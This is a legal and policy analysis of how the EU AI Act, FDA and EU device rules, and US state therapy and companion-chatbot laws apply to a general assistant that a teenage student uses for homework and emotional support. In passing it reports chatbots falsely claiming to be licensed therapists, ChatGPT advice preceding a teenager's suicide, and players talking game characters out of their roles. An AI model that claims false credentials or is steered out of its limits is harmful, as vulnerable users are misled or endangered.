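Article 25(1) moves the provider's duties to another party in three situations. Two apply when someone puts their own name on a system that is already high-risk, or substantially modifies one. The third, which is more important for general-purpose assistants, applies when a deployer or other third party makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. That party then becomes the system's provider.

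Suppose the student's school uses the assistant to mark final exams, although the company has clearly excluded this use. The school would probably take on the provider's duties because it has given the system a new purpose. Those duties include technical documentation for a model the school didn't build. Under Article 25(2), the original company must normally cooperate with the new provider, but it doesn't have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives companies another reason to write exclusions.

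If the company's marketing was broad and paragraph 12 applies, however, the assistant was high-risk from the start, and the school did not make it so. The company remains the provider, and the school has only a deployer's duties unless it rebrands or substantially modifies the system. Paragraph 12 therefore helps determine whether a chatbot company or its customers must do most of the compliance work, which is probably one reason it attracts so much attention.

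DLA Piper describes an alternative view that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended by the provider, but Article 25 can lead to much the same result by making the user a provider. This approach works tolerably well for a bank or a school, which can adopt a policy and employ someone to check compliance. It works badly for the student, who uses the assistant for private purposes and is not a deployer. It would be strange to expect a 16-year-old to assess a system's conformity because she asked it which course to take.

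### Combined systems and agents

Classifying a system by its purpose requires knowing where the system begins and ends, which isn't always clear. The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This stops providers from dividing a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts. In one of its examples, software for judges extracts facts from claims and groups similar cases. Those functions might qualify for the Article 6(3) exception on their own, but the combination is high-risk if the software also finds past rulings and suggests text for the new ruling.

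The same principle covers agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of linked actions. If a school's supplier connected a tutoring agent to an enrollment agent so that the tutor's marks determined students' courses, the classification would cover the combination, even if the supplier called the tutor a separate product.

The draft is less clear about what happens when a user connects the systems. The student might ask her assistant to fill in the school's online course form and attach her score, and the school's enrollment agent might use the score to place her. Together the two systems would be doing something listed in Annex III. But the draft refers to linked actions that serve "an intended high-risk purpose", and perhaps neither company intended this one. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may explain who is responsible in such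 cases.

The draft does let part of a system stay outside the high-risk classification if that part is genuinely separable, goes into service independently and doesn't contribute to a high-risk purpose. A company could therefore offer schools a grading product while keeping its general chatbot separate. Separating the tutor from the friend in the student's assistant would be much harder, because both are the same model answering in the same window.

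### When the rules apply

None of these high-risk duties applies to the student's assistant yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the Annex I route.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. Companies that follow the published standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so the missing standards leave them less certain about what to do.

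The Act also has a transitional rule for older systems. According to the European Commission, the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before a cutoff date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. If a new model counts as a significant change in design, a chatbot company that replaces its model several times a year probably couldn't rely on this rule for long.

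## When conversation counts as treatment: medical-device and therapy-licensing rules

A psychologist who led the student through the exercise in turn 7 would need a license, and a company that sold software for that purpose might need a regulator's approval. Licensing law limits who may provide protected services. Whether a product falls under medical-device law depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Device law probably doesn't apply to the student's assistant, because its maker never mentions therapy, but some of the newer licensing laws might.

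### How the FDA establishes intent

In the US, software is a medical device if the company responsible for it intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, applies this definition to "AI therapists" and similar products.

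The FDA's rule on intent is *Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. It refers to "objective intent", which the FDA infers from evidence such as the company's statements, the product's design, or the circumstances of its distribution, not from what managers privately have in mind. Those circumstances include the company knowing that people use the product for a purpose that the company neither labels nor advertises.

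The American rule is therefore potentially wider than the EU AI Act's "intended purpose", which rests on the provider's own materials. Chatbot companies know that people bring emotional problems to their products, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on this. Under the American rule, a firm doesn't acquire a new intended use solely because it knows that health care providers use its device for that purpose. But this protection applies only to devices that the FDA has already authorized or exempted from premarket notification. The student's assistant is neither, and the student isn't a health care provider.

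Under the text, the FDA could cite the company's knowledge of conversations like turn 7 as evidence of intent, but it doesn't have to. Knowledge that a few percent of users want emotional support would be weak evidence by itself. The case would be much stronger if the company had also written instructions for guiding anxious users through therapy exercises, or put a button for those exercises on the home screen.

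Executives' remarks can also count as evidence of a medical purpose. In *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, comparing ChatGPT to a team of PhD-level experts in one's pocket, and argue that such language extends to therapy. Altman's remark is weak evidence of a medical purpose because it mentions no disease and would equally support an intention to give tax advice.

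### Stress and anxiety disorders

US law excludes software from the device definition if it serves a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA updated its policy on such "general wellness" products in January 2026. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) quotes some of the agency's examples. A claim to promote relaxation or manage stress is a wellness claim, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder brings the product under regulation. Either claim could be made about the exercise in turn 7 with no change to its wording.

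It is hard to tell whether the student is stressed or has a disorder. Nerves before an algebra test would be stress. The FDA's briefing paper lists panic among the anxiety disorders, but a person can have panic attacks without having a disorder, and nobody has examined her. A company that sells a stress app can decide how to label it, but a general assistant's purpose depends on her request, and she may not know herself whether she is stressed or ill.

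Wellness products must also be low risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), a product fails this condition if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. A chatbot that improvises advice for distressed people might well fail on the third ground. But the January guidance doesn't specifically address AI products, and the Congressional Research Service notes that developers can't always tell whether the policy covers theirs.

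The FDA might not enforce its device requirements even if the assistant had a medical purpose. It chooses not to enforce them for some low-risk software, including an app that gives people with diagnosed psychiatric conditions a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises. Turn 7 looks much like this, but the app helps diagnosed patients keep up coping skills, whereas the student has no diagnosis and may have no other care. The assistant also fits its exercise to whatever she types, so nobody could have checked the wording in advance.

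### The advisory committee's hypothetical chatbot

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health. By then, the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools.

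The committee instead discussed a hypothetical product, which the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes as a prescription chatbot that treats major depressive disorder in adults who are not in therapy. The agency then proposed three extensions. The maker would first sell the chatbot without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis, then let it diagnose and treat depression without a clinician, and finally extend it to several conditions related to sadness, in users who might have no diagnosis.

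Members thought all three extensions were much riskier than the prescription version, and that the last was the riskiest. They were also strongly uncomfortable with children or adolescents using such a product without a prescription or a clinician. The last extension is the version most like the student's assistant, which will discuss any condition with anyone. The main difference is that the extension's maker claims it diagnoses and treats people. The product that most worried the committee therefore resembles the general assistants its chair had set aside.

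Several speakers objected to this division. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a gray area in which companies market a product one way but people use it as a mental-health tool. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, argued that wellness and treatment overlap, and that vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. A chatbot's role could therefore shift from wellness support to treatment within a single conversation.

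Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health app called Ash, was content with the existing rules and argued that well-designed wellness products can remain low risk under them. The meeting changed no rules, but the committee wanted precise definitions to separate therapy from wellness. It also advised that a product's function should not shift away from its intended use. That is reasonable to ask of a depression chatbot but hard to apply to a product whose maker left its uses open.

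### The European definition

EU law reaches a similar result through a narrower test. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, software is a device when its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor, predict, treat or alleviate disease. *AI Companions for Mental Health* (Gennari and Palmieri, 2026) reports that the Court of Justice of the EU gave the manufacturer's stated purpose a decisive role in doubtful cases in *Brain Products* (2012) and *Snitem* (2017). On that approach, a study assistant is not a medical device, even while it leads someone through a therapy exercise.

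This also rules out the only way turn 7 could have made the assistant high-risk under the AI Act. Gennari and Palmieri expect companion software to fall into the highest device class if its effects could include a patient's death. If the company did offer the assistant for panic attacks, it would need the outside assessment required for such devices, which would also bring it under the Act's high-risk rules. A company would therefore take on both medical-device and high-risk AI duties only if it named a medical purpose.

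### Three state models for therapy chatbots

Licensing laws regulate the service, so a company's description of its product should matter less. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, September 2026) counts at least eight states with laws specifically on mental-health chatbots: Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. The first three passed theirs in 2025 and used quite different tests.

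**Illinois** has the broadest wording. *Public Act 104-0054* (HB 1806) says nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. A company can therefore break the law by providing therapy, even if it never claims to offer any.

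Turn 7 fits the definition well, because the exercise is meant to reduce the student's fear. The word "improve" might also cover the sympathy in turn 4, but that reading would bar every chatbot in Illinois from comforting anyone. A court would probably require something closer to what therapists do.

The company would have two main defenses. It could argue that services "provided to" treat someone must have treatment as their purpose, and that its service is meant to help with studying. If a court agreed, the company's intentions would matter after all. It could also rely on the act's exceptions, which cover religious counseling, peer support, and public self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. Peer support has to come from individuals with lived experience of mental illness or of recovery from substance use, so a chatbot can't qualify. The self-help exception is more promising.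 A printed workbook with the same exercise is plainly self-help material, but an assistant that applies the exercise to the student's own fears and answers what she writes is more like a service. The act doesn't define the boundary between the two.

The act is much more specific about licensed professionals. They may not let AI detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering empathy in response to distress. A therapist who gave the student this assistant to use between appointments would face a clearer prohibition than the company that offers it to everyone. The state can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the act doesn't specify whether a violation is one message, one session or the whole product.

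The **Nevada** Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) covers both programming and claims. It forbids companies to offer a system that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental-health care if a human provided it. The comparison with a human makes this a test of what the system does, but the word "specifically" narrows it considerably. A model that learned cognitive behavioral therapy from its training text, along with many other subjects, was probably not specifically programmed to provide it.

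A second clause forbids companies to state or imply that a system can provide professional care, or that it is a therapist, counselor or doctor. Statements made by the system itself violate the clause only if the company knowingly caused or programmed them. If the assistant spontaneously told the student that it was her therapist, the company wouldn't automatically have broken the law, but it would have more trouble claiming it didn't know after a hundred users had complained about the same thing. Penalties run up to $15,000 per violation.

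Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of a counselor, psychologist or social worker. This clause depends on how the school uses the system, so a school that used the student's assistant for this work would break the law even if the company had programmed it only for homework.

**Utah** permits but regulates mental-health chatbots. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), HB 452 covers chatbots that are comparable to a licensed therapist and that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or treat mental-health conditions. The definition excludes technology that only gives scripted output. The law would therefore not cover a fixed version of the exercise in turn 7, but it might cover the assistant's improvised version.

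A reasonable person who read only the company's marketing would expect a study aid, but might think differently after turn 7, particularly if the exercise worked. The definition doesn't make clear whether to judge the product by its marketing, by its typical behavior or by what this user saw.

The timing of Utah's disclosure duties shows that legislators had dedicated products in mind. Under the Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025), a mental-health chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the user can access its features, when the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. If the student's assistant became a mental-health chatbot only at turn 7, it would already have missed the time for the first disclosure.

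Utah's law is unusual in giving companies a reason to accept the mental-health chatbot label. A supplier can have a defense against licensing charges if it adopts a written safety policy. The National Law Review explains that the supplier must also have filed the policy with the state and been following it at the time of the alleged violation. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* adds that fines for breaking the chatbot law are at most $2,500 per violation and that users can't sue under it. Because the defense is written for mental-health chatbots, a general-assistant company that wanted it would probably have to treat its product as one, which most such companies have been careful not to do.

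The table gives the most likely result for the two turns under each test, and the effect of a notice that the assistant is not a therapist and doesn't treat illness.

| Rule | Turn 6: explaining panic attacks | Turn 7: therapy exercise | Effect of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA intended use | Not a device | Probably not a device, unless design or known use shows a medical purpose | Helps, if the rest of the evidence agrees with it |
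| EU device definition | Not a device | Not a device | Helps most here, since stated purpose is decisive |
| Illinois ban on providing therapy | Probably allowed as education | Possibly banned | Supports the self-help exception but can't secure it |
| Nevada ban on programming | Allowed | Probably allowed | None |
| Nevada ban on claims | Allowed | Allowed, if nobody claims that it is professional care | Helps, but doesn't excuse a contrary claim elsewhere |
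| Utah definition | Probably outside | Possibly inside | Bears on what a reasonable person would believe |

A notice can therefore change the legal result without changing what happens to the student. At the FDA's meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that people often ignore frequent alerts, and Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders alone can't overcome the tendency to trust automated advice. Dignum and colleagues recommend regular reminders that a chatbot is not a therapist, but consider them only a partial solution. They worry more about what they call function creep, in which people who have come to trust a system for small matters start using it for serious ones. This is roughly what happened to the student that evening, and a notice she saw when she installed the app would have done little to prevent it.

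### Claims to hold a license

Some laws forbid false credentials regardless of the nature of the conversation. According to Tobey and colleagues, several of the 12 state laws on companion chatbots bar companies from programming or permitting a product to present itself as a mental-health professional or as able to provide licensed care. Colorado's law, which takes effect in 2027, extends the ban to other professions, including dietitians and attorneys.

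These clauses still work well when an assistant changes roles. If the assistant told the student in turn 7 that it was a licensed counselor, the statement would be false regardless of its role in turn 1. Regulators could search for such statements in test conversations without deciding whether the product is mainly a tutor or a friend. Two researchers, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, told the FDA's committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

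Role-play is the difficult case. Suppose the student had asked the assistant to pretend to be a therapist named Dr. Lee, and it had answered in character. She would know she had invented Dr. Lee, but a ban on "permitting" such representations could cover the reply. A single improvised scene might not meet Nevada's knowledge requirement, however.

The greater weakness of these clauses is their narrow scope. The assistant in the sample conversation claims no credentials, so it could lead the student through a whole course of therapy without breaking a ban on false titles. Connecticut goes further for minors. With narrow exceptions, companies there may not offer them a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of "offering mental health services". If the assistant qualifies as a companion chatbot, turn 7 would count against the company under that capability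 test even if the student had never asked for the exercise.

Other bills apply the licensing approach beyond therapy. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026) describes a Virginia bill, HB 669, that as introduced would have prohibited using chatbots for a long list of licensed services, from architecture to veterinary medicine. A general assistant can discuss most of these subjects within a week. Such a law would need a workable way to distinguish information from professional service in every listed occupation, and Illinois hasn't fully done this for therapy.

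### Should function replace stated purpose?

Gennari and Palmieri want regulators to look at what a system does as well as what its maker says. They would presume that an AI companion needs health-related scrutiny, and where appropriate assessment as a medical device, when several of these features are present:

- It answers expressions of distress with tailored guidance or reassurance.
- It sustains a dialogue with elements of counseling, such as reframing or coping strategies.
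- It adapts to the user on the basis of earlier conversations or inferred mental states.
- People can foreseeably rely on it instead of, or alongside, professional care.
- Vulnerable people, such as minors, use it or are likely to.

They include general-purpose assistants among the systems that can act as companions. The student's conversation shows at least four of the five features, and the second is doubtful because the exercise takes up only one turn of eight. Under this proposal, stated purpose would still count but could no longer decide the matter alone. In Europe, national courts could ask the Court of Justice to adopt this reading of the existing law, so legislators wouldn't have to rewrite it.

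The main argument for the change is that the present test rewards companies for being vague about what their products are for. If two companies offer the same exercise to the same anxious teenager, the one that runs trials and states its product's purpose takes on heavier duties, even though the other's vagueness does not benefit users.

Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* defends the current test. It argues that mental-health chatbots offer general coping skills, mindfulness exercises and reframing in the style of cognitive behavioral therapy, but don't assess users or tailor interventions to a condition, and that their makers don't claim to treat anything. Apps that do claim to treat a diagnosed condition, such as Rejoyn and DaylightRx, are already regulated as devices. It also argues that extending those rules to other mental-health chatbots would add costs, starting with a registration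 fee of $11,423 a year, and make cheap support harder to get while therapists are scarce.

The point about access is serious, but the claim that these products treat nothing is less convincing. Reason itself cites a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among users of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth, and reducing symptoms is what a treatment for depression does. Therabot is also a poor example of a product that needs no supervision, because its team monitored all messages in nearly real time during the trial and intervened when necessary. The trial is good evidence that a purpose-built chatbot can help under those conditions, but weak evidence about a general assistant that no clinician is monitoring.

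Reason also praises dedicated apps because, unlike ChatGPT and Claude, they are designed specifically for sensitive conversations. That design may make them safer, but in Nevada specific programming triggers the ban. A company that made its product safer for distressed users could therefore move it closer to a prohibited category, while a general assistant that handled the same conversations less carefully could remain outside it.

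The functional test is also hard to apply in practice because device regulation needs a defined use to evaluate. Each digital mental-health device the FDA has authorized is for a specific condition, such as insomnia, and that condition determines whom to enroll in a trial, how long to follow them and what counts as improvement. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot work, warned the committee against rigid, diagnosis-specific approval because patients often have several conditions at once. Broader approvals would help the maker of a therapy chatbot, but the maker of a general assistant still wouldn't know what to test, since one user may want help with panic attacks and the next with a cover letter.

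It is also unclear whether the five features should be judged for a single session or for a whole product. Reframing happens in a particular session, but foreseeable reliance depends on the product and all its users. If regulators judged whole products, nearly every general assistant with a memory would probably qualify. Its maker would then have to validate it clinically or stop it from offering the exercise, and the second option is much cheaper. The student would then get only the advice from turn 6, to tell a parent or a doctor. That might be better for her if it got her to a doctor, and worse if it ended the conversation.

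The proposal would work better if regulators applied it to individual functions. The FDA already regulates products function by function, so a company could build therapy exercises as a distinct, tested feature and have the assistant hand the student over to it at turn 7. The assistant would need to recognize reliably when a study session was no longer just about studying, but the clinical trial would cover a specific feature.

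### A system confined to one role

A medical AI is much easier to categorize if it has only one job. For example, one might issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription at first and later check only a sample.

Prescribing requires a license, as therapy does, and a wrong prescription can do harm. But what this system is for is hard to dispute, because its stated purpose matches what it can do. If a patient told it about panic attacks, its reply would matter, but it couldn't move from prescribing for skin conditions to prescribing for psychiatric ones, because its list includes no treatment for them.

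The short list also makes supervision practical. Each decision leaves a separate record that a physician can compare with the patient's symptoms and mark as right or wrong, so a regulator could loosen its oversight in stages based on the results. A therapy exercise leaves no comparable record, because the treatment is the conversation, and its quality may depend on what the assistant remembered from last week or failed to ask. A company could confine a therapy chatbot in a similar way by scripting it, which may be why Utah's definition excludes scripted products. But a scripted assistant would give the student the same worksheet as everyone else and couldn't respond to what she wrote on it.

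## How companion-chatbot laws define the product and whom they exempt

A companion-chatbot law applies to a company only if its product meets the law's definition. A covered company must disclose that the product is an AI, keep a protocol for users who mention suicide and, in most of these states, add protections for minors. The student's assistant is a hard case because it acts as her friend in only two of eight turns.

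Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 1, 2026, according to Tobey and colleagues. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Since September 1, California and New York have each enacted a second law that adds duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states for the year, most of which have not become law.

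### Capability, behavior and intent

*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts companion-chatbot bills according to whether they define the product by what it can do, how it behaves, or what its developer intended it for.

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, is the model for the capability approach. The law defines a companion chatbot as having a natural-language interface and giving "adaptive, human-like responses", as every current general assistant does. To qualify, a chatbot must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

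TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that these phrases were vague. It asked whether a mock job interview meets a social need, and whether a model that draws on earlier queries is sustaining a relationship. *SB 243* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, answered that social needs are the needs for belonging that friends, partners and relatives usually meet, so a mock interview would not normally count. Recalling earlier conversations would count as sustaining a relationship, because real relationships develop that way. On this reading, turn 4 shows that the student's assistant can act as a friend, and turn 5 shows that it can carry the friendship over from one week to the next.

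As with any capability test, the result doesn't depend on her conversation. The drawback of the social-needs test is that it excludes very few general models, since nearly all of them can comfort a lonely person who asks.

A chatbot may need to remember past interactions to meet the definition, but the word "including" makes this uncertain because it could introduce either requirements or examples. If it introduces examples, an assistant that retains nothing between conversations could still qualify by providing companionship within a single one. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) treats the ability to recall past interactions as necessary, which seems the more natural reading of a law about relationships.

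New York's 2025 law, S-3008C, defines an AI companion by its behavior. In Gluck and Fryc's summary, a companion retains information from earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue on personal topics. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes California's definition as slightly broader, because that definition doesn't mention retained information or unprompted questions.

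The student's assistant clearly shows the first and third behaviors. The second depends on turn 4, where the assistant asks how long she has felt alone. She hadn't asked for help with her loneliness, so the question goes beyond what she wanted. But she had just mentioned feeling alone, so a company could argue that she prompted the question. Bills in Virginia and Tennessee drop the requirement that the questions concern emotions, so a tutor might meet this part of the definition by asking whether she would like to try another problem.

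A behavioral test also needs a rule for how often the behavior must occur. If one conversation is enough, almost any assistant with a memory will eventually qualify. If the behavior has to be typical, somebody must sample many conversations and do so again after each update.

The intent approach comes from the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that covers chatbots that developers design or market to simulate interpersonal or emotional relationships. The student's eight turns don't bear directly on this definition. Her assistant's maker advertises study help, so the assistant probably falls outside it, although a prosecutor could cite the memory function and warm tone as evidence that the maker designed it to simulate a relationship.

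ChatGPT might be easier to bring under an intent test. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman has likened ChatGPT to the sentient AI in the film *Her* and announced that it can "act like a friend". An intent test could therefore put two nearly identical assistants in different categories because one company's chief executive has said more about its product in public.

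A narrow definition still makes sense for the GUARD Act because the bill would ban AI companions for minors, and a definition that covered general assistants would also deprive the student of her algebra help. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar concern in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a California bill with a behavioral definition. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangerous behavior. Newsom warned that this could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on such products for minors.

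### The broad definition in five states

According to Tobey and colleagues, the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video, whether or not there is any sign of a relationship. The student's assistant meets this definition at turn 1, when it explains how to factor a quadratic.

A model that changes roles within a conversation still meets this definition because every role involves conversation. But the definition also covers products not ordinarily considered companions, so these states use exemptions to exclude them. For a general assistant, the dispute is then over whether it fits an exemption rather than whether it is a companion.

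The same conversation gives these results:

| Definition | Relevant evidence | Likely result for the student's assistant | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: California's SB 243 | Sympathy in turn 4 and memory in turn 5, though neither has to occur | Companion chatbot | Removing the memory function, on the stricter reading |
| Behavior: New York's 2025 law | The question in turn 4, the recollection in turn 5 and the personal talk in turns 4 to 6 | Probably an AI companion, if the question counts as unprompted | A model that asks fewer personal questions |
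| Intent: the GUARD Act bill | The company's marketing and design choices | Probably not a companion | Advertising the assistant as someone to talk to |
| Broad: Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | Any turn | Covered | An exemption |

Many legislatures have not yet chosen between these definitions. Gluck and Fryc list 2026 bills from Florida, Missouri and Oklahoma under both the capability and the intent approach, so one bill could cover a general assistant that another bill in the same state does not. Michigan's SB 760, which follows New York's behavioral approach, has passed one chamber.

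### Whether SB 243 covers general assistants

Some documents from SB 243's passage suggest that the law excludes general assistants. The committee analysis of July 2025 contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini" with platforms like Replika and Character.ai, whose makers explicitly market them as companions. John Bennett, the committee's consultant, repeats the contrast in his floor analysis that September, *SB 243* (2025). A company could cite both analyses to argue that the law doesn't cover its product.

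But the July analysis, which Bennett also prepared, addresses the question directly in a later passage. TechNet and its allies had complained that the definition included general-purpose models. Bennett replied that people form intense attachments to these models too, citing a *New York Times* profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after telling it to act like a neglectful boyfriend. Bennett called including them "essential". The September analysis omits this passage but refers to the committee's version for the full discussion. The contrast with ChatGPT therefore seems to describe how companies market their products, not which products the bill was meant to cover.

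In July, the bill exempted only customer-service bots, but the enacted law also exempts several kinds of business and productivity tools. A company could argue that the legislature narrowed the law in response to the trade groups. That argument would be more convincing if the new exemptions covered general assistants, but they apply only to bots with limited uses.

Later events also support reading SB 243's definition to cover general-purpose models. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, a second companion-chatbot law that keeps the same definition. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting advice from ChatGPT. That name would be odd if the law didn't cover ChatGPT. The committee's 2026 analysis states that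 general-purpose models "can also be companion chatbots", and TechNet, which opposed parts of the bill, agreed that the definition includes them.

None of this binds a court, which would start from the text, and what legislators thought in 2026 is weaker evidence of what they meant in 2025. Lawyers who have read the text disagree mainly about simpler products. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that the definition may cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with seemingly innocuous purposes. Another law firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, thinks the law excludes transactional bots that handle a single interaction. Eichen and Leong expect it to cover "some general purpose chatbots", since a system need not be designed for companionship. A general assistant with a memory fits the definition much more clearly than a website's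 help bot does, and the student's assistant is probably covered.

Even so, SB 243 would have changed little about her evening, since she knows she is talking to software, doesn't mention suicide or self-harm, and never states her age. The law's protections for users known to be minors are a disclosure that the chatbot is AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit content.

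SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, makes the definition matter much more. According to Eichen and Leong, it replaces SB 243's rules for minors and requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Most of the new duties start on July 1, 2027. One is to turn off persistent memory for children by default, so the assistant could no longer bring up the falling-out in turn 5 unless somebody had changed the setting.

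Whether an assistant counts as a companion should depend on what the whole product can do, including functions that are off for a particular user. Otherwise, if the definition requires memory, an operator could turn memory off for the student, as the law requires by default, and escape the law's remaining duties toward her.

### Exemptions for bots "used only for" one purpose

Tobey and colleagues found that all of the 12 state laws except Hawaii's exempt some business or narrow-purpose chatbots. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operational purposes, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance.

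This wording suits a product that does one job, but it works badly for one that answers anything, because it doesn't settle whether the company's use or the customer's use counts. Suppose an airline puts a general model behind its help page, and a stranded passenger spends half an hour telling it about their divorce. If the passenger's use counts, the bot is no longer used only for customer service, and the airline may lose its exemption because of one conversation. If the airline's use counts, the bot remains exempt however many passengers confide in it.

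The second reading is more practical because the airline can know its legal position in advance, but it shares the weakness of the EU AI Act's stated-purpose test. The Future of Privacy Forum notes the same uncertainty about support tools that also answer general questions or hold broader conversations.

The student's assistant doesn't qualify for the exemption on either reading. She uses it for friendship, and its maker offers it for study and everyday questions, but the list of exempt uses includes none of these. "Productivity and analysis related to source information" might cover summarizing an article she pasted in, but probably not a conversation about panic attacks.

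Legislators could replace "only" with "primarily". The airline would then keep its exemption even if the passenger's use counted, because most passengers ask about flights. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many proposals do not specify whether an exclusion applies when a system's primary purpose falls within an exempt category.

For general assistants, the change would probably go too far, because Adam's Law might no longer cover ChatGPT, the product that led to its passage. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for about 2% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's 2025 usage study, so companionship would not be its primary purpose by volume, nor would it be by the company's own description. ChatGPT would still have to fit one of the exempt categories, but "productivity" is broad enough that a good lawyer could argue it does.

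A primary-purpose test therefore helps with a bot that has one main job and a few stray conversations, but for an assistant with dozens of uses, it lets many harmless conversations outweigh a smaller number of risky ones. Legislators could instead assess each function separately, as the FDA does with medical products, and exempt an assistant's algebra help but not its companionship.

Adam's Law adds two exclusions based on who offers the chatbot, one for colleges that offer it solely for educational use and one for employers that make it available to their own personnel. The college exclusion would probably still apply if a student confided in the college's assistant late at night, because it depends on how the college offers the assistant. It doesn't extend to high schools, such as the one the 16-year-old attends.

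### Exemptions based on what a product cannot do

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 243 exempts video game bots that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit content. To qualify, a company has to limit what the bot can discuss as well as describe its purpose.

This limit works much better when users try to change a bot's role. A player can ask a shopkeeper character for therapy, but the exemption applies only if the character can't provide it. A regulator can check this by playing the game and asking the character for therapy. If the character runs on a general model, an instruction in the system prompt may not be enough, since players are good at talking characters out of their roles, so the company would probably need separate filters as well.

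Several bills apply a similar exemption beyond games. Gluck and Fryc report that most intent-based definitions exclude systems limited to contextualized replies on narrow topics. A tutor that answered only math questions would fit this exclusion well. To stay within it, the tutor would have to change the subject if a student said she had no friends.

Confining a product in this way makes it less helpful to users in distress. A narrow tutor couldn't explain panic attacks in turn 6 or suggest telling a parent or a doctor. SB 243's game exemption also frees the company from the law's duty to refer users to a crisis service when they mention self-harm. A child may well mention it to a game character, particularly a friendly one. Legislators could keep the exemption but still require a fixed referral message, which the game could show without having the character discuss self-harm.

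SB 243's remaining exemption covers stand-alone consumer devices such as voice-activated assistants. A kitchen speaker that sets timers is an obvious example. It would be much harder to justify exempting a speaker that runs a general model and remembers the user's falling-out from last week, because it would do by voice what the rest of the definition describes. The voice mode of the student's app probably wouldn't qualify, since an app on a phone is not a stand-alone device.

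### Assistants inside other services, and who wrote the exemption

Some bills also exempt chatbots housed within another service. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills from Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but all except Georgia's added this exemption.

There is a reasonable case for some such exemption. Companies now put small AI helpers into word processors, banking apps and online shops, and few people use those products for companionship. Without an exemption, a law with a broad definition would require a crisis protocol for each helper.

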